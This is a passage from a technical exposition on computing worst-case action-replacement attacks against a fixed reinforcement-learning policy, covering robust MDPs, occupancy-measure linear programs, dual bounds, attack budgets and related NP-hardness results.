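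This uncertainty set is rectangular. Li and colleagues call a set (s,a)-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of sets, one for each state-action pair, so any choice at one pair can be combined with any choice at another. In the two-step chain, the attacker picks x between 0 and 1 in the first state and y between 0 and 1 in the second, so the possible environments form a square. A constraint such as x + y ≤ 1 would cut off a corner of the square, and the set would no longer be a product.

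An s-rectangular set is a product over states only. It can describe an adversary that may interfere on at most a fifth of visits to a state, whatever action the victim intends there. The adversary then has to decide how to divide its interference among the victim's intended actions within a state, but it can still treat each state separately. Li and colleagues cite a proof that rectangular problems with polyhedral sets are solvable in polynomial time, whereas robust policy evaluation over non-rectangular sets is strongly NP-hard.

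If rewards depend on the executed action, each replacement action determines both a reward and a row of transition probabilities, so the uncertainty set for (s,a) must be the convex hull of the pairs (r(s,ā), P(·|s,ā)). *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows such joint sets. Tessler and colleagues show that their probabilistic model, in which the adversary takes control with a fixed probability, is also a rectangular robust MDP, but their formula minimizes over rewards and transitions separately. Read literally, it would let the adversary combine the low reward of one replacement with the bad next state of another, which no actual attack could do. The equivalence holds when the same adversary policy determines both rewards and transitions.

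The link gives a geometric reason why pure replacements are enough. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that every distribution in a polytope is a mixture of its finitely many corners, so the environment's continuous choice reduces to a finite one. Each corner of U(s,a) is a row P(·|s,ā) for some admissible replacement ā, so there are at most as many corners as admissible replacements. A general uncertainty set described by inequalities can have exponentially many corners, too many to list in practice.

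*Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) uses the corners to turn a robust MDP into a turn-based stochastic game, in which two players control different states. The conversion takes time linear in the size of the problem and the number of corners, and it works for the average return as well as for discounted returns in similar constructions. When the victim policy is fixed, the victim's moves become chance and only the adversary is left to choose, so the game is again an MDP. (If the victim also optimises, both players remain.)

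Robust MDP research also confirms that memory does not help the adversary. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the evaluation of a fixed policy as an "adversarial MDP" in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities. An adversary that can change these probabilities based on the whole history reaches the same value as one that fixes them permanently. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the same equality for a large class of robust MDPs.

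### Knowledge, memory and observation

To write down the attack MDP, the adversary must know P, r and π. If it does not, it can learn an attack by interacting with the victim, for example with Q-learning, which estimates the values in the Bellman equation from experience. McMahan and colleagues show that a number of interactions polynomial in the problem's size is enough. This bound does not account for the risk of detection. A real adversary would have to try many poor attacks on a live system while it learned, and each one could alert the owner. The owner can run the same experiments in a simulator, but the worst case found there may differ from the real system's.

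The victim may remember part of the past, as long as its memory is finite. The adversary then adds the memory's contents to its own state and tracks how its interference will change them. McMahan and colleagues show that the size of the meta-MDP remains polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim policy, when the policy is written as a table from histories to action probabilities. That table can be enormous, since a manager who considers the stock on each of the last five days has 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible histories. The guarantee is of little use for a neural network with memory, because even a fairly small network can distinguish far too many histories to list.

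The same caution applies to attacking several victims at once. McMahan and colleagues treat the victims as a single victim with joint actions, but ten victims with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions.

Finally, the adversary must observe the environment's state for its problem to be an MDP. It does not need to observe the intended action; without it, as in the model of Nie and colleagues, the problem is still an MDP with s alone as the state. If the adversary cannot tell some states apart, its problem is partially observable, and its best choice may depend on everything it has seen so far. Even finding the best memoryless attack is then NP-hard in general.

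## The linear program over occupancy measures

The attack problem becomes convex when the adversary optimizes over how often each combination of state, intended action and executed action occurs, instead of over the probability of each replacement. The damage and the constraints are linear in these frequencies, so the problem is a linear program. Value iteration on the Bellman equation also finds an optimal attack, and is usually faster for the basic problem. But it chooses each replacement separately, whereas the linear program can also handle limits on the attack as a whole, such as a cap on the expected number of replacements.

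### The chain with new unknowns

In the two-step chain, let u be the probability that a run includes a push in the first state, and z the probability that it includes a push in the second. A run reaches the second state only after a push in the first, so z cannot exceed u. The second push causes the failure, so the damage is z. The adversary's problem is therefore to

maximise z subject to 0 ≤ z ≤ u ≤ 1,

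and the solution is u = z = 1.

In the old notation, u = x and z = xy. The product is now a single unknown, and the adversary recovers y by dividing z by u. This works because the second push probability matters only through the product xy, and because every z between 0 and u corresponds to a valid y. The same substitution fails in the maximum-cut problem because each unknown appears in several products, which therefore cannot vary independently.

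The square of possible pairs (x, y) becomes a triangle of pairs (u, z) with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The point halfway between never pushing and always pushing is u = z = 0.5, where the damage is 0.5. The corresponding attack pushes half the time in the first state and always in the second. Averaging the push probabilities gave an attack with damage of only 0.25.

The flat spot at x = y = 0 also disappears, because in the triangle a small step from (0, 0) towards (1, 1) raises the damage immediately. This step corresponds to setting y = 1 and then raising x.

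### Occupancy measures and the flow constraint

For a discounted process, the occupancy measure of an attack is

ξ(s,a,ā) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a, ā_t = ā).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. If a run ended after each step with probability 1 − γ, ξ(s,a,ā) would be the probability that its last step has state s, intended action a and executed action ā.

Many tables of non-negative numbers are not the occupancy measure of any attack, because a run has to get to a state before it can spend time there. Let d(s) again be the discounted share of time in state s. The first step contributes (1 − γ)μ(s), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Every later visit to s follows a step in some state s′ with some executed action ā′, which leads to s with probability P(s|s′,ā′). The visit comes one step later, so it counts for γ times as much. Adding these contributions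 gives

d(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′,ā′} P(s|s′,ā′) ξ(s′,a′,ā′).

On each visit to s, the victim intends a with probability π(a|s), whatever the adversary did earlier. The share of time in which the state is s and the victim intends a is therefore π(a|s)d(s). The adversary can only divide this share among the admissible replacements, so

Σ_ā ξ(s,a,ā) = π(a|s) [ (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′,ā′} P(s|s′,ā′) ξ(s′,a′,ā′) ].

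This is the flow constraint, and there is one for each pair (s,a). It is linear in ξ because π, μ, P and γ are known numbers. The only other conditions are that ξ is nonnegative and that it is zero for inadmissible replacements. The flow constraints already make the entries of ξ sum to 1. If T is their total, adding all the flow constraints gives T = (1 − γ) + γT, so T = 1.

The factor π(a|s) has to multiply both the starting term and the term for later visits, but Russo and Proutiere omit it from the starting term in their appendix. Summing their constraints gives 1 on the left and |A|(1 − γ) + γ on the right, where |A| is the number of actions. For the shop, with 36 possible orders and γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 2.75, so no attack satisfies the constraints as printed. In the corresponding constraint in *TRAM* (2024), which covers a fixed policy without an adversary, π(a|s) multiplies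 both terms. The same display in Russo and Proutiere also minimises the adversary's reward instead of maximising it, and attaches the wrong state to one of the flows. These look like notational slips, since the standard theorem Russo and Proutiere cite applies to the corrected program.

For the average return, the adversary sets γ = 1, which removes the starting term, and requires the entries of ξ to sum to 1. Belomestny and colleagues give this version for ordinary Markov decision processes in which the long-run share of time in each state does not depend on the starting state.

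### Recovering the attack

Each time the combination (s,a,ā) occurs, it does immediate damage c(s,a,ā). The expected discounted damage is therefore

damage = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a,ā} ξ(s,a,ā) c(s,a,ā),

which is linear in ξ whether rewards depend on the intended or the executed action.

Linearity holds even if runs can loop. In an earlier example, each step gives the victim a reward of 1 and a push ends the run, so with γ = 0.9 a push probability of p gives a return of 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). Let v be the expected discounted number of steps and w the expected discounted number of pushes. The first step always takes place, and each later one follows a step without a push, so v = 1 + 0.9(v − w), or v = 10 − 9w. The return is v, which falls linearly from 10 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. The return is curved in p because p is the ratio w/v. At p = 0.5, w is about 0.91, so pushing half the time does about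 91 per cent of the harm of always pushing.

To turn a solution of the linear program into an attack, the adversary divides each flow by the total for its pair:

φ(ā|s,a) = ξ(s,a,ā) / Σ_b ξ(s,a,b),

where b runs over all replacements. This recovers a valid attack from every feasible ξ. Adding the flow constraints for all intended actions in a state shows that the bracket in them equals d(s). Every feasible ξ therefore has the form d(s)π(a|s)φ(ā|s,a), with φ defined by the division. Substituting this form back into the constraints gives

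d(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_φ(s|s′) d(s′).

The real shares of time under φ satisfy the same equations. These equations have only one solution because I − γP_φ is invertible, so d must be the real shares and ξ the real occupancy measure of φ. The linear program therefore has no spurious solutions, and its optimum equals the worst damage.

The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of an adversary that tosses a coin once, before the run, to choose between two attacks. The division turns this average into an attack that does not depend on the outcome of the toss. At each pair, this attack mixes the two original attacks in proportion to how often each reaches that pair. In the chain, only the attack that always pushes reaches the second state, so the recovered attack always pushes there.

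The division is undefined (0/0) at a pair that the run never visits. If the victim never intends a in s, the adversary has nothing to decide. If the run never reaches s under the attack, the adversary can choose any admissible replacement without changing the damage. In the chain, for example, u = 0 forces z = 0, and every value of y fits.

Strictly, stationary policies and feasible measures correspond one-to-one only if runs visit every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the correspondence a bijection, and *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a textbook theorem by Puterman to the same effect. Belomestny and colleagues restrict the claim to reachable states, while *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) maps each measure to a set of policies.

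An arbitrary choice at unvisited states can still weaken the attack if the tester's model is slightly wrong, since a real run may reach a state that the model rules out. The tester can avoid this by giving every state a small positive starting probability. Because a single attack is optimal from all starting states, an attack that is optimal for the altered starting probabilities is also optimal for the original ones. Very small flows can also make the recovered probabilities inaccurate. If a solver returns flows with errors of about 10⁻⁷ and a pair's total flow is 10⁻⁶, these probabilities can be wrong by about 0.1.

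Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure. Russo and Proutiere encounter a problem that combines a long-run average with a discounted return, which requires two measures, ξ₀ and ξ₁. Both must come from the same attack, so at every pair

ξ₀(s,a,ā) Σ_b ξ₁(s,a,b) = ξ₁(s,a,ā) Σ_b ξ₀(s,a,b).

This condition contains products of unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex again. They fix this by replacing the average with a discounted quantity that uses the same γ, which is a good approximation when γ is close to 1.

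### Size and running time

With 36 states and 10 actions, the linear program has 36 × 10 × 10 = 3,600 unknowns, 360 flow constraints and 3,600 non-negativity constraints on ξ. If every replacement is admissible, there are 10³⁶⁰ deterministic attack policies. The shop has 36 possible orders, so its linear program has 46,656 unknowns and 1,296 flow constraints.

If the victim never randomises, we can again drop the intended action a and use ξ(s,ā). The smaller case then has 360 unknowns and 36 flow constraints. We can also drop a for a victim that randomises if each state has the same admissible set for every intended action and the immediate damage depends on only one of the two actions. Knowing the intended action then doesn't help the adversary choose a replacement. But if an order can change by at most 3 items, the admissible set depends on the intended order, so we have to keep a. We also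 have to keep it if we need to count how often the adversary interferes, because interference means ā differs from a.

Linear programming has a stronger running-time guarantee than value iteration. Belomestny and colleagues note that linear programming solves a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the length of the input, provided that all the numbers are rational. Value iteration's running time can grow exponentially with the number of digits in γ. With γ = 0.999999, which has only six decimal places, value iteration can need about 6.9 million sweeps to cut the error by a factor of 1,000.

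The feasible set is a polytope, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that for ordinary policies, the corners are the deterministic policies. In the attack problem, the corners are likewise the attacks that use a single replacement at each visited pair, which confirms that an optimal attack need not randomise.

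The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the polytope. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) proves that the method can take exponentially many moves when it uses Cunningham's rule to choose the next corner, even on linear programs that come from Markov decision processes. The polynomial guarantee comes from other algorithms, such as interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the polytope.

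### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one unknown for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each unknown. For the attack problem, the dual has an unknown D(s,a) for each flow constraint:

minimise Σ_{s,a} μ(s)π(a|s) D(s,a)

subject to D(s,a) ≥ c(s,a,ā) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,ā) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) D(s′,a′) for every pair (s,a) and every admissible ā.

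The right-hand side is the bracket from the Bellman equation. The dual requires only that D(s,a) be at least as large as each bracket, and the minimisation lowers it to the largest one. But at pairs that the optimal attack never reaches, D can stay above its true value because lowering it would not improve the objective. Giving every state a positive starting probability prevents this at every pair that can occur. In the case with 36 states and 10 actions, the dual has 360 unknowns and 3,600 inequalities.

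In the undiscounted chain, the constraints that matter are D₁ ≥ D₂ for a push in the first state and D₂ ≥ 1 for a push in the second. The smallest possible D₁ is therefore 1, which equals the worst damage.

Any table D that satisfies the inequalities gives an upper bound on the damage of every attack, because the intermediate D terms cancel along a run, as in the proof that attacks need no memory. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) uses this cancellation for runs of fixed length and shows that the best such bound equals the optimum of the occupancy program. A crude but valid choice sets every entry of D to c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest possible immediate damage.

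A valid table D is useful for testing because it limits how far a trained attack can be from the worst case. If the attack does damage of 70 and D gives a bound of 75, the worst possible damage is between 70 and 75. Anyone who knows P, r and π can check the table by evaluating the 3,600 inequalities, without trusting the program that produced it.

An optimal attack sends positive flow only through replacements whose dual inequality holds with equality. These are the replacements that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Researchers often start from the program for D rather than the one over occupancy measures. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from the program for D for ordinary agents and obtains the occupancy measure as the dual variable.

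### A victim that also optimises

The program is linear only because the victim's policy π is fixed. If π is also unknown, the flow constraint contains the product of two unknowns, π(a|s) and d(s), so it is bilinear and its solution set is not convex. For example, suppose the process spends a fraction d of its time in a state where the victim intends "hold" with probability q, so that the flow is f = qd. The points (q, d, f) = (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) satisfy this equation, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0) does not, because f would have to be 0.25.

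The substitution from the chain still works when both policies are chosen for the same objective. For example, a researcher looking for the policy most vulnerable to attack can treat the flows as the only unknowns and read both π and φ off the solution. A defender can't do this, because a single maximisation over ξ would choose both policies to increase the damage, and the defender needs a victim policy that reduces it.

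For a fixed π, the dual is a minimisation problem. The defender also wants to minimise, so the two can be combined into one minimisation over π and D. But the constraints then contain π(a′|s′)D(s′,a′), another product of unknowns.

As with the adversary's own problem, non-convexity doesn't settle how hard the defender's problem is. If the adversary changes only actions and both sides observe the state, the damage W(s) under optimal play from state s satisfies

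W(s) = min_a max_{ā∈A(s,a)} [ c(s,a,ā) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,ā) W(s′) ].

The victim picks the action whose worst replacement does the least harm. Repeated updates converge to W for the same reason that ordinary value iteration converges.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge with no penalty or take a road with a penalty of 2. The adversary can turn an attempt to cross the bridge into a fall with a penalty of 10, but it cannot interfere on the road. The robot takes the bridge if it expects no attack and the road if it expects one. Choosing between them by coin toss would give an average penalty of 6 under attack. Randomising does not protect the robot because the adversary sees the intended action before it interferes. McMahan and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the victim doesn't need to randomise.

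They model the defence problem as a turn-based game, in which the victim and the adversary move in different states. Their polynomial-time method finds an optimal stationary defence for a victim that observes the true state, if the adversary's only aim is to minimise the victim's return. For discounted runs, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a fixed victim, because the theorem they cite (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2013) treats γ as a constant. It is a long-standing open problem whether such games have an algorithm that is also polynomial in the number of digits of γ.

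For runs of fixed length, McMahan and colleagues claim that their algorithm finds an optimal defence even if the adversary has aims other than harming the victim. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes the adversary's best response to each action and then picks the victim's best action. Their proof assumes that an optimal defence is also optimal from every later step, which can be false for such adversaries. For example, suppose the adversary first steers the run to state A or state B. In B the victim gets 10 and the adversary gets 0. In A the victim chooses between an action that gives each side 1 and an action that gives the victim 0 and the adversary −5.

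Under the backward method, the victim would choose the action in A that gives each side 1, so the adversary steers to A and the victim gets 1. If the victim commits in advance to the punishing action in A, the adversary prefers B and the victim gets 10. The backward method can therefore fail in general, although it is safe when the adversary's gain is exactly the victim's loss.

If the adversary can falsify observations, the defence problem remains NP-hard even when the defence may depend only on the current observation. The proof by McMahan and colleagues allows the adversary exactly one false observation in each state, so the adversary has no choices. The victim then faces an ordinary decision problem in which it cannot tell some states apart. That problem is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from the victim's missing information.

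Convex Markov games, which Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2024, let players have aims that are not sums of rewards. For example, an adversary might want the shop's stock levels to follow a chosen distribution as closely as possible. If such an aim is a concave function of ξ, attacking a fixed victim is still a convex program, though no longer a linear one. Belomestny and colleagues give imitating an expert's occupancy measure and rewarding a policy for randomness as two examples for ordinary agents. In general, these aims have no Bellman equation, because the benefit of visiting one state can depend on how often the run visits the others.

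*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies two players with directly opposed aims of this kind. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other's problem is convex in its own occupancy measure. But each player's set of possible measures changes with the other's policy. The paper therefore has the players adjust their policies instead, since the policies available to one player don't depend on the other's choice. It uses the occupancy measure in a penalty term that stabilises the process.

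This is the first proof that such methods reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that runs can start in every state, and the bound grows as the smallest starting probability shrinks. An action attack fits the model if the players take turns, but then every pair (s,a) at which the adversary might move must have a positive starting probability.

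In general, the bound grows as ε^(−5.5) for one of the paper's two algorithms and as ε^(−6) for the other. At ε = 0.01, these factors alone are 10¹¹ and 10¹². Kalogiannis and colleagues tested the algorithms on a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds a useless fourth move and has players remember the previous round. Over 100 random starts, the amount a player could gain by deviating fell to a small positive value. They attribute this remaining gain to the penalty term. For ordinary damage, alternating the minimum and maximum is simpler and does not leave such a bias.

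## Limits on how often the adversary may interfere

An adversary may be unable to interfere at every step, because each replacement takes effort or risks discovery. A tester then wants to know the worst damage that limited interference can do, which depends heavily on the kind of limit. A per-step size limit, such as "change each order by at most 3 items", restricts each replacement but still lets the adversary interfere at every step. An average budget caps the expected number of replacements per run, while a hard budget caps the number in every run. A tester may also require a deterministic attack under an average budget, because such an attack is easier to reproduce.

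The table compares the sets of attacks these limits permit. The last column gives the worst damage in the two-step chain, assuming a budget of one replacement or, for the size limit, that a push is admissible.

| Limit | Convex in the policy? | Convex in the occupancy measure? | Optimal attack | Worst damage in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step size | yes | yes | deterministic and stationary | 1 |
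| Average budget | not in general | yes | stationary, randomises at one pair (s,a) at most | 1/2 |
| Hard budget | not in general | yes, if the state includes the remaining budget | deterministic, depends on the remaining budget | 0 |
| Average budget, deterministic attack | no | no | NP-hard to find in general | 0 |

The policy problem is non-convex even with the size limit, because the damage is non-concave in the policy. But the size limit needs no new method, since it is only a choice of admissible sets.

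### An average budget in the two-step chain

With push probabilities of x and y, a run contains x + xy pushes on average, so a budget of one push requires

x(1 + y) ≤ 1.

The attacks (1, 0) and (1/2, 1) both use exactly one push on average. Their midpoint, (3/4, 1/2), uses 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 pushes on average, which exceeds the limit. The set of permitted attacks is therefore non-convex.

In the occupancy variables u = x and z = xy, the expected number of pushes is simply u + z, and the adversary's problem is to

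maximise z subject to 0 ≤ z ≤ u ≤ 1 and u + z ≤ 1.

Since z cannot exceed u, the budget gives 2z ≤ 1. The best choice is u = z = 1/2, with damage of 1/2. Dividing as before gives x = 1/2 and y = 1, so the adversary pushes twice in half of the runs and never in the other half.

A deterministic attack can't do this. If it pushes in both states, it uses two pushes in every run, and if it pushes in only one, it causes no failure. A hard budget of one push per run also prevents failure, because a failure takes two pushes in the same run.

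### Adding the budget to the linear program

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with limits on the expected totals of one or more costs. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, cites Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the fact that linear programming finds optimal randomised policies in polynomial time. In the attack problem, the cost is 1 whenever the executed action differs from the intended one. A budget of B replacements adds one inequality to the flow constraints:

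Σ_{s,a} Σ_{ā≠a} ξ(s,a,ā) ≤ (1 − γ)B.

The inequality is linear, so the problem stays a linear program. For the shop, it raises the number of constraints from 1,296, all of them flow constraints, to 1,297. For average returns, the right-hand side is instead the share of steps on which the adversary may interfere. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the corresponding program for ordinary agents.

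The discounted version gives later replacements less weight. At γ = 0.95, a replacement at step 14 counts as just under half a replacement. A tester might prefer to discount damage at 0.95 and replacements at 0.99, but using two discount factors brings back products of unknowns. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard in constrained problems with several discount factors. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, some optimal policy becomes stationary and deterministic after a certain step, but before then it may randomise and depend on the time. If runs have a fixed length, the adversary can avoid this difficulty by adding the time to the state, which lets it weight each step's damage and replacements separately.

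### How much randomising an average budget requires

At a corner of a linear program's feasible set, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints. The shop's program has 1,297 constraints and 1,296 pairs (s,a). If every pair occurs, each has at least one positive flow, so at most one pair can have a second. An optimal attack can therefore use a single replacement at every pair except one, where it may mix two. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that with M limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In the chain, the optimal attack randomises in the first state and always pushes in the second.

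The geometry also shows that the optimal attack is an even mixture of never pushing and always pushing, because the line u + z = 1 cuts the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1) of the chain's triangle of feasible pairs (u, z) at its midpoint, which is the optimum. With N limits, an optimum mixes at most N + 1 deterministic policies. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves this for discounted costs in continuous time, and Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove it in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* for undiscounted totals like those in the chain. Only binding limits count toward N. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers the bound to r + 1, where r is the dimension of the space that the binding limits span.

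The adversary can toss its coin once before the run or each time it reaches the pair where it randomises. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, studies when a randomised policy can be split into a mixture of deterministic ones, with one chosen before the run. The expected damage and the expected number of replacements are the same, but individual runs can look very different. Suppose a run stays in one state for 100 steps, each replacement does damage of 1, and the average budget is 50. Tossing a coin at every step gives about 50 replacements per run, while tossing it only at the start gives either 100 or none. An average budget permits both, so it does little to limit the damage in the worst single run.

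An average budget also makes the optimal attack depend on where the run starts. With a budget of half a push, the best attack from the chain's first state is x = 1/4 and y = 1. If the run starts in the second state, y = 1 uses a whole push, so the adversary has to lower y to 1/2. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains the same effect in a related problem, where the best action in one state depends on the actions chosen elsewhere because the state doesn't include information about resources. Giving every state a small starting probability, which was harmless in the basic problem, may therefore change the optimal attack.

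### The price of one more replacement

The budget inequality adds one unknown to the dual program, its Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the rate at which the worst damage rises as the budget grows. In the chain, the worst damage with a budget of B pushes is B/2 until B reaches 2, so each extra push up to that point adds 1/2 to the damage.

Each additional replacement usually adds less damage as the budget grows, because the adversary uses its most effective replacements first. Suppose half of all runs enter the chain and the other half reach a state where a single push does damage of 1. The adversary uses the first half-push of its average budget in the single-push state, which adds damage at a rate of 1 per push. It uses the next full push on the chain, at a rate of 1/2 per push. Beyond a budget of 1.5, the damage is already 1 and further replacements add nothing. An owner can use these rates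 to judge whether a safeguard that reduces the number of replacements an adversary can make is worth paying for.

The multiplier also gives another way to solve the problem. For a fixed λ, the adversary pays λ for each replacement and no longer has a budget, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

D_λ(s,a) = max_{ā∈A(s,a)} [ c(s,a,ā) − λ·1{ā≠a} + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,ā) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) D_λ(s′,a′) ]

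Here 1{ā≠a} equals 1 when the adversary interferes and 0 otherwise. In the undiscounted chain, always pushing gives the adversary 1 − 2λ and never pushing gives it 0, so it pushes twice if λ is below 1/2 and never if λ is above 1/2. No value of λ makes an average of one push per run strictly better than both alternatives. At λ = 1/2 the two deterministic attacks tie, and the adversary mixes them to use exactly its budget.

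For any λ ≥ 0, the best penalised value plus λB is also an upper bound on the worst damage. An attack that stays within the budget incurs a penalty of at most λB, so its damage is at most its penalised value plus λB. In the chain with B = 1, λ = 0.4 gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and λ = 0.5 gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true optimum. By linear-programming duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst damage under an average budget.

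### A hard budget

Suppose the adversary may make at most k replacements in any run. A policy that depends only on the current pair (s,a) cannot keep count, so the adversary adds the number of replacements it has left, b, to its state. The Bellman equation becomes

D(s,a,b) = max_ā [ c(s,a,ā) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,ā) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) D(s′,a′,b′) ],

where b′ = b if the adversary leaves the action alone and b′ = b − 1 if it replaces it. When b = 0, the only option is ā = a. The attack MDP now has k + 1 copies of each pair. For the shop, a hard budget of 10 replacements increases the number of states from 1,296 to 14,256, which is still easy to handle.

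In the chain with k = 1, a push in the first state leaves b = 0 in the second, so the adversary must hold there. The worst damage is 0. With k = 2, the worst damage is 1, or γ with discounting.

An adversary with a hard budget replaces an action when the extra damage exceeds the value of saving the replacement for later. That value is the expected difference between D(s′,a′,b) and D(s′,a′,b − 1), discounted by one step. It plays the role of λ, but it changes with the state and the remaining budget. The adversary may therefore leave an action alone early in a run and replace the same action in the same state later.

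The hard limit is non-convex when the state doesn't include the remaining budget. In the chain, a memoryless attack respects a budget of one only if x = 0 or y = 0. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) violates the limit because it sometimes pushes twice. Using the original occupancy measure doesn't remove the non-convexity in general. Suppose every run passes through two states in turn, whatever the adversary does. Pushing only in the first state or only in the second respects a hard budget of one. But the average of the two occupancy measures corresponds to a memoryless attack that pushes with probability one half in each state, so a quarter of its runs contain two pushes. In the enlarged process, where the state includes the remaining budget, the adversary can see whether it has already pushed, and its problem is again a linear program.

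Randomising doesn't help the adversary under a hard budget. McMahan and Zhu prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that respects the same limit and does at least as well. A randomised attack amounts to a random choice among deterministic attacks. Each of these must respect a hard budget, so the adversary can pick the best one and use it every time. An average budget limits only the average across the attacks, so the adversary can include some that exceed it.

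The number of states stays manageable if the budget limits how many replacements the adversary makes, but it can become very large if replacements have different costs. If the shop's adversary can change at most 100 items over the whole run, the remaining budget takes 101 values, which gives about 131,000 states. If the limit is instead 1,000 dollars, counted in cents, the remaining budget takes 100,001 values, which gives about 130 million states. Adding one digit to the budget multiplies the number of states by about ten, so the method isn't polynomial in the length of the input.

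McMahan and Zhu show that this problem is NP-complete in general, even with one state and two actions. Their reduction starts from the knapsack problem, in which a thief chooses items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. Each time step stands for one item. In an attack version, interfering at that step takes the item, which uses up budget equal to its weight and does damage equal to its value. They also prove that with two or more such limits, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. That result doesn't carry over directly to attacks, since an adversary can always respect its budgets by never interfering.

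Every attack that stays within a hard budget of k also stays within an average budget of k. The small linear program for the average budget is therefore a relaxation of the hard-budget problem. It allows more attacks, so its value is an upper bound on the damage. The bound can be loose, as in the chain, where it is 1/2 and the true value is 0.

### Why insisting on a deterministic attack makes the problem hard

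Even a one-step attack can be hard to optimise when the budget limits the average number of pushes and the adversary may not randomise. Suppose a run starts in one of three states with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a push in any of them does damage of 1, and the budget is an average of 0.62 pushes per run. A deterministic adversary must choose a set of states whose probabilities add up to at most 0.62. If it chooses the most common state, adding either of the others would exceed the budget, so its expected damage is 0.40. The best choice is the other two states, with expected damage of 0.60. A randomising adversary can use the whole budget and do expected damage of 0.62.

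With 100 starting states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to consider. Finding the set whose total probability comes closest to the budget without exceeding it is the subset-sum problem, an NP-hard special case of the knapsack problem.

Feinberg's paper shows that loops can make deterministic attacks hard to find as well. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a directed graph has a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. In the construction, as restated in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018), each of the n nodes becomes a state, each outgoing arc becomes an action, and every run starts at node 1. The constraint requires the expected discounted number of visits to node 1 to equal 1/(1 − γⁿ).

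A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a node by the same arc, so it either returns to node 1 every ℓ steps or never returns. If it returns, the discounted number of visits to node 1 is 1 + γ^ℓ + γ^{2ℓ} + … = 1/(1 − γ^ℓ). With five nodes and γ = 0.9, the possible values are as follows.

| Steps between visits to node 1 | Discounted visits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 2.91 |
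| 5 | 2.44 |
| never returns | 1 |

Only a policy that returns after exactly five steps meets the target of 2.44, and such a policy must visit all five nodes. An algorithm that could find a deterministic policy satisfying the constraint would therefore find a Hamiltonian cycle whenever one exists.

A randomised policy can meet the target without such a cycle. In an example from Eshragh and colleagues, the policy goes from node 1 to node 4 with probability γ² and to node 2 otherwise. The first route returns to node 1 after three steps, and the second stays in a loop between nodes 2 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the number of visits V satisfies V = 1 + 0.81 × 0.729 × V, which again gives 2.44. The policy randomises only at node 1, in line with the rule of one extra action per constraint.

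To turn the construction into an attack, let each visit to node 1 do 1 unit of damage and use 1 unit of the budget, and set the budget to 1/(1 − γⁿ). A deterministic stationary attack can then do damage equal to the whole budget only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. This budget counts visits instead of replacements, which the subset-sum example covers directly.

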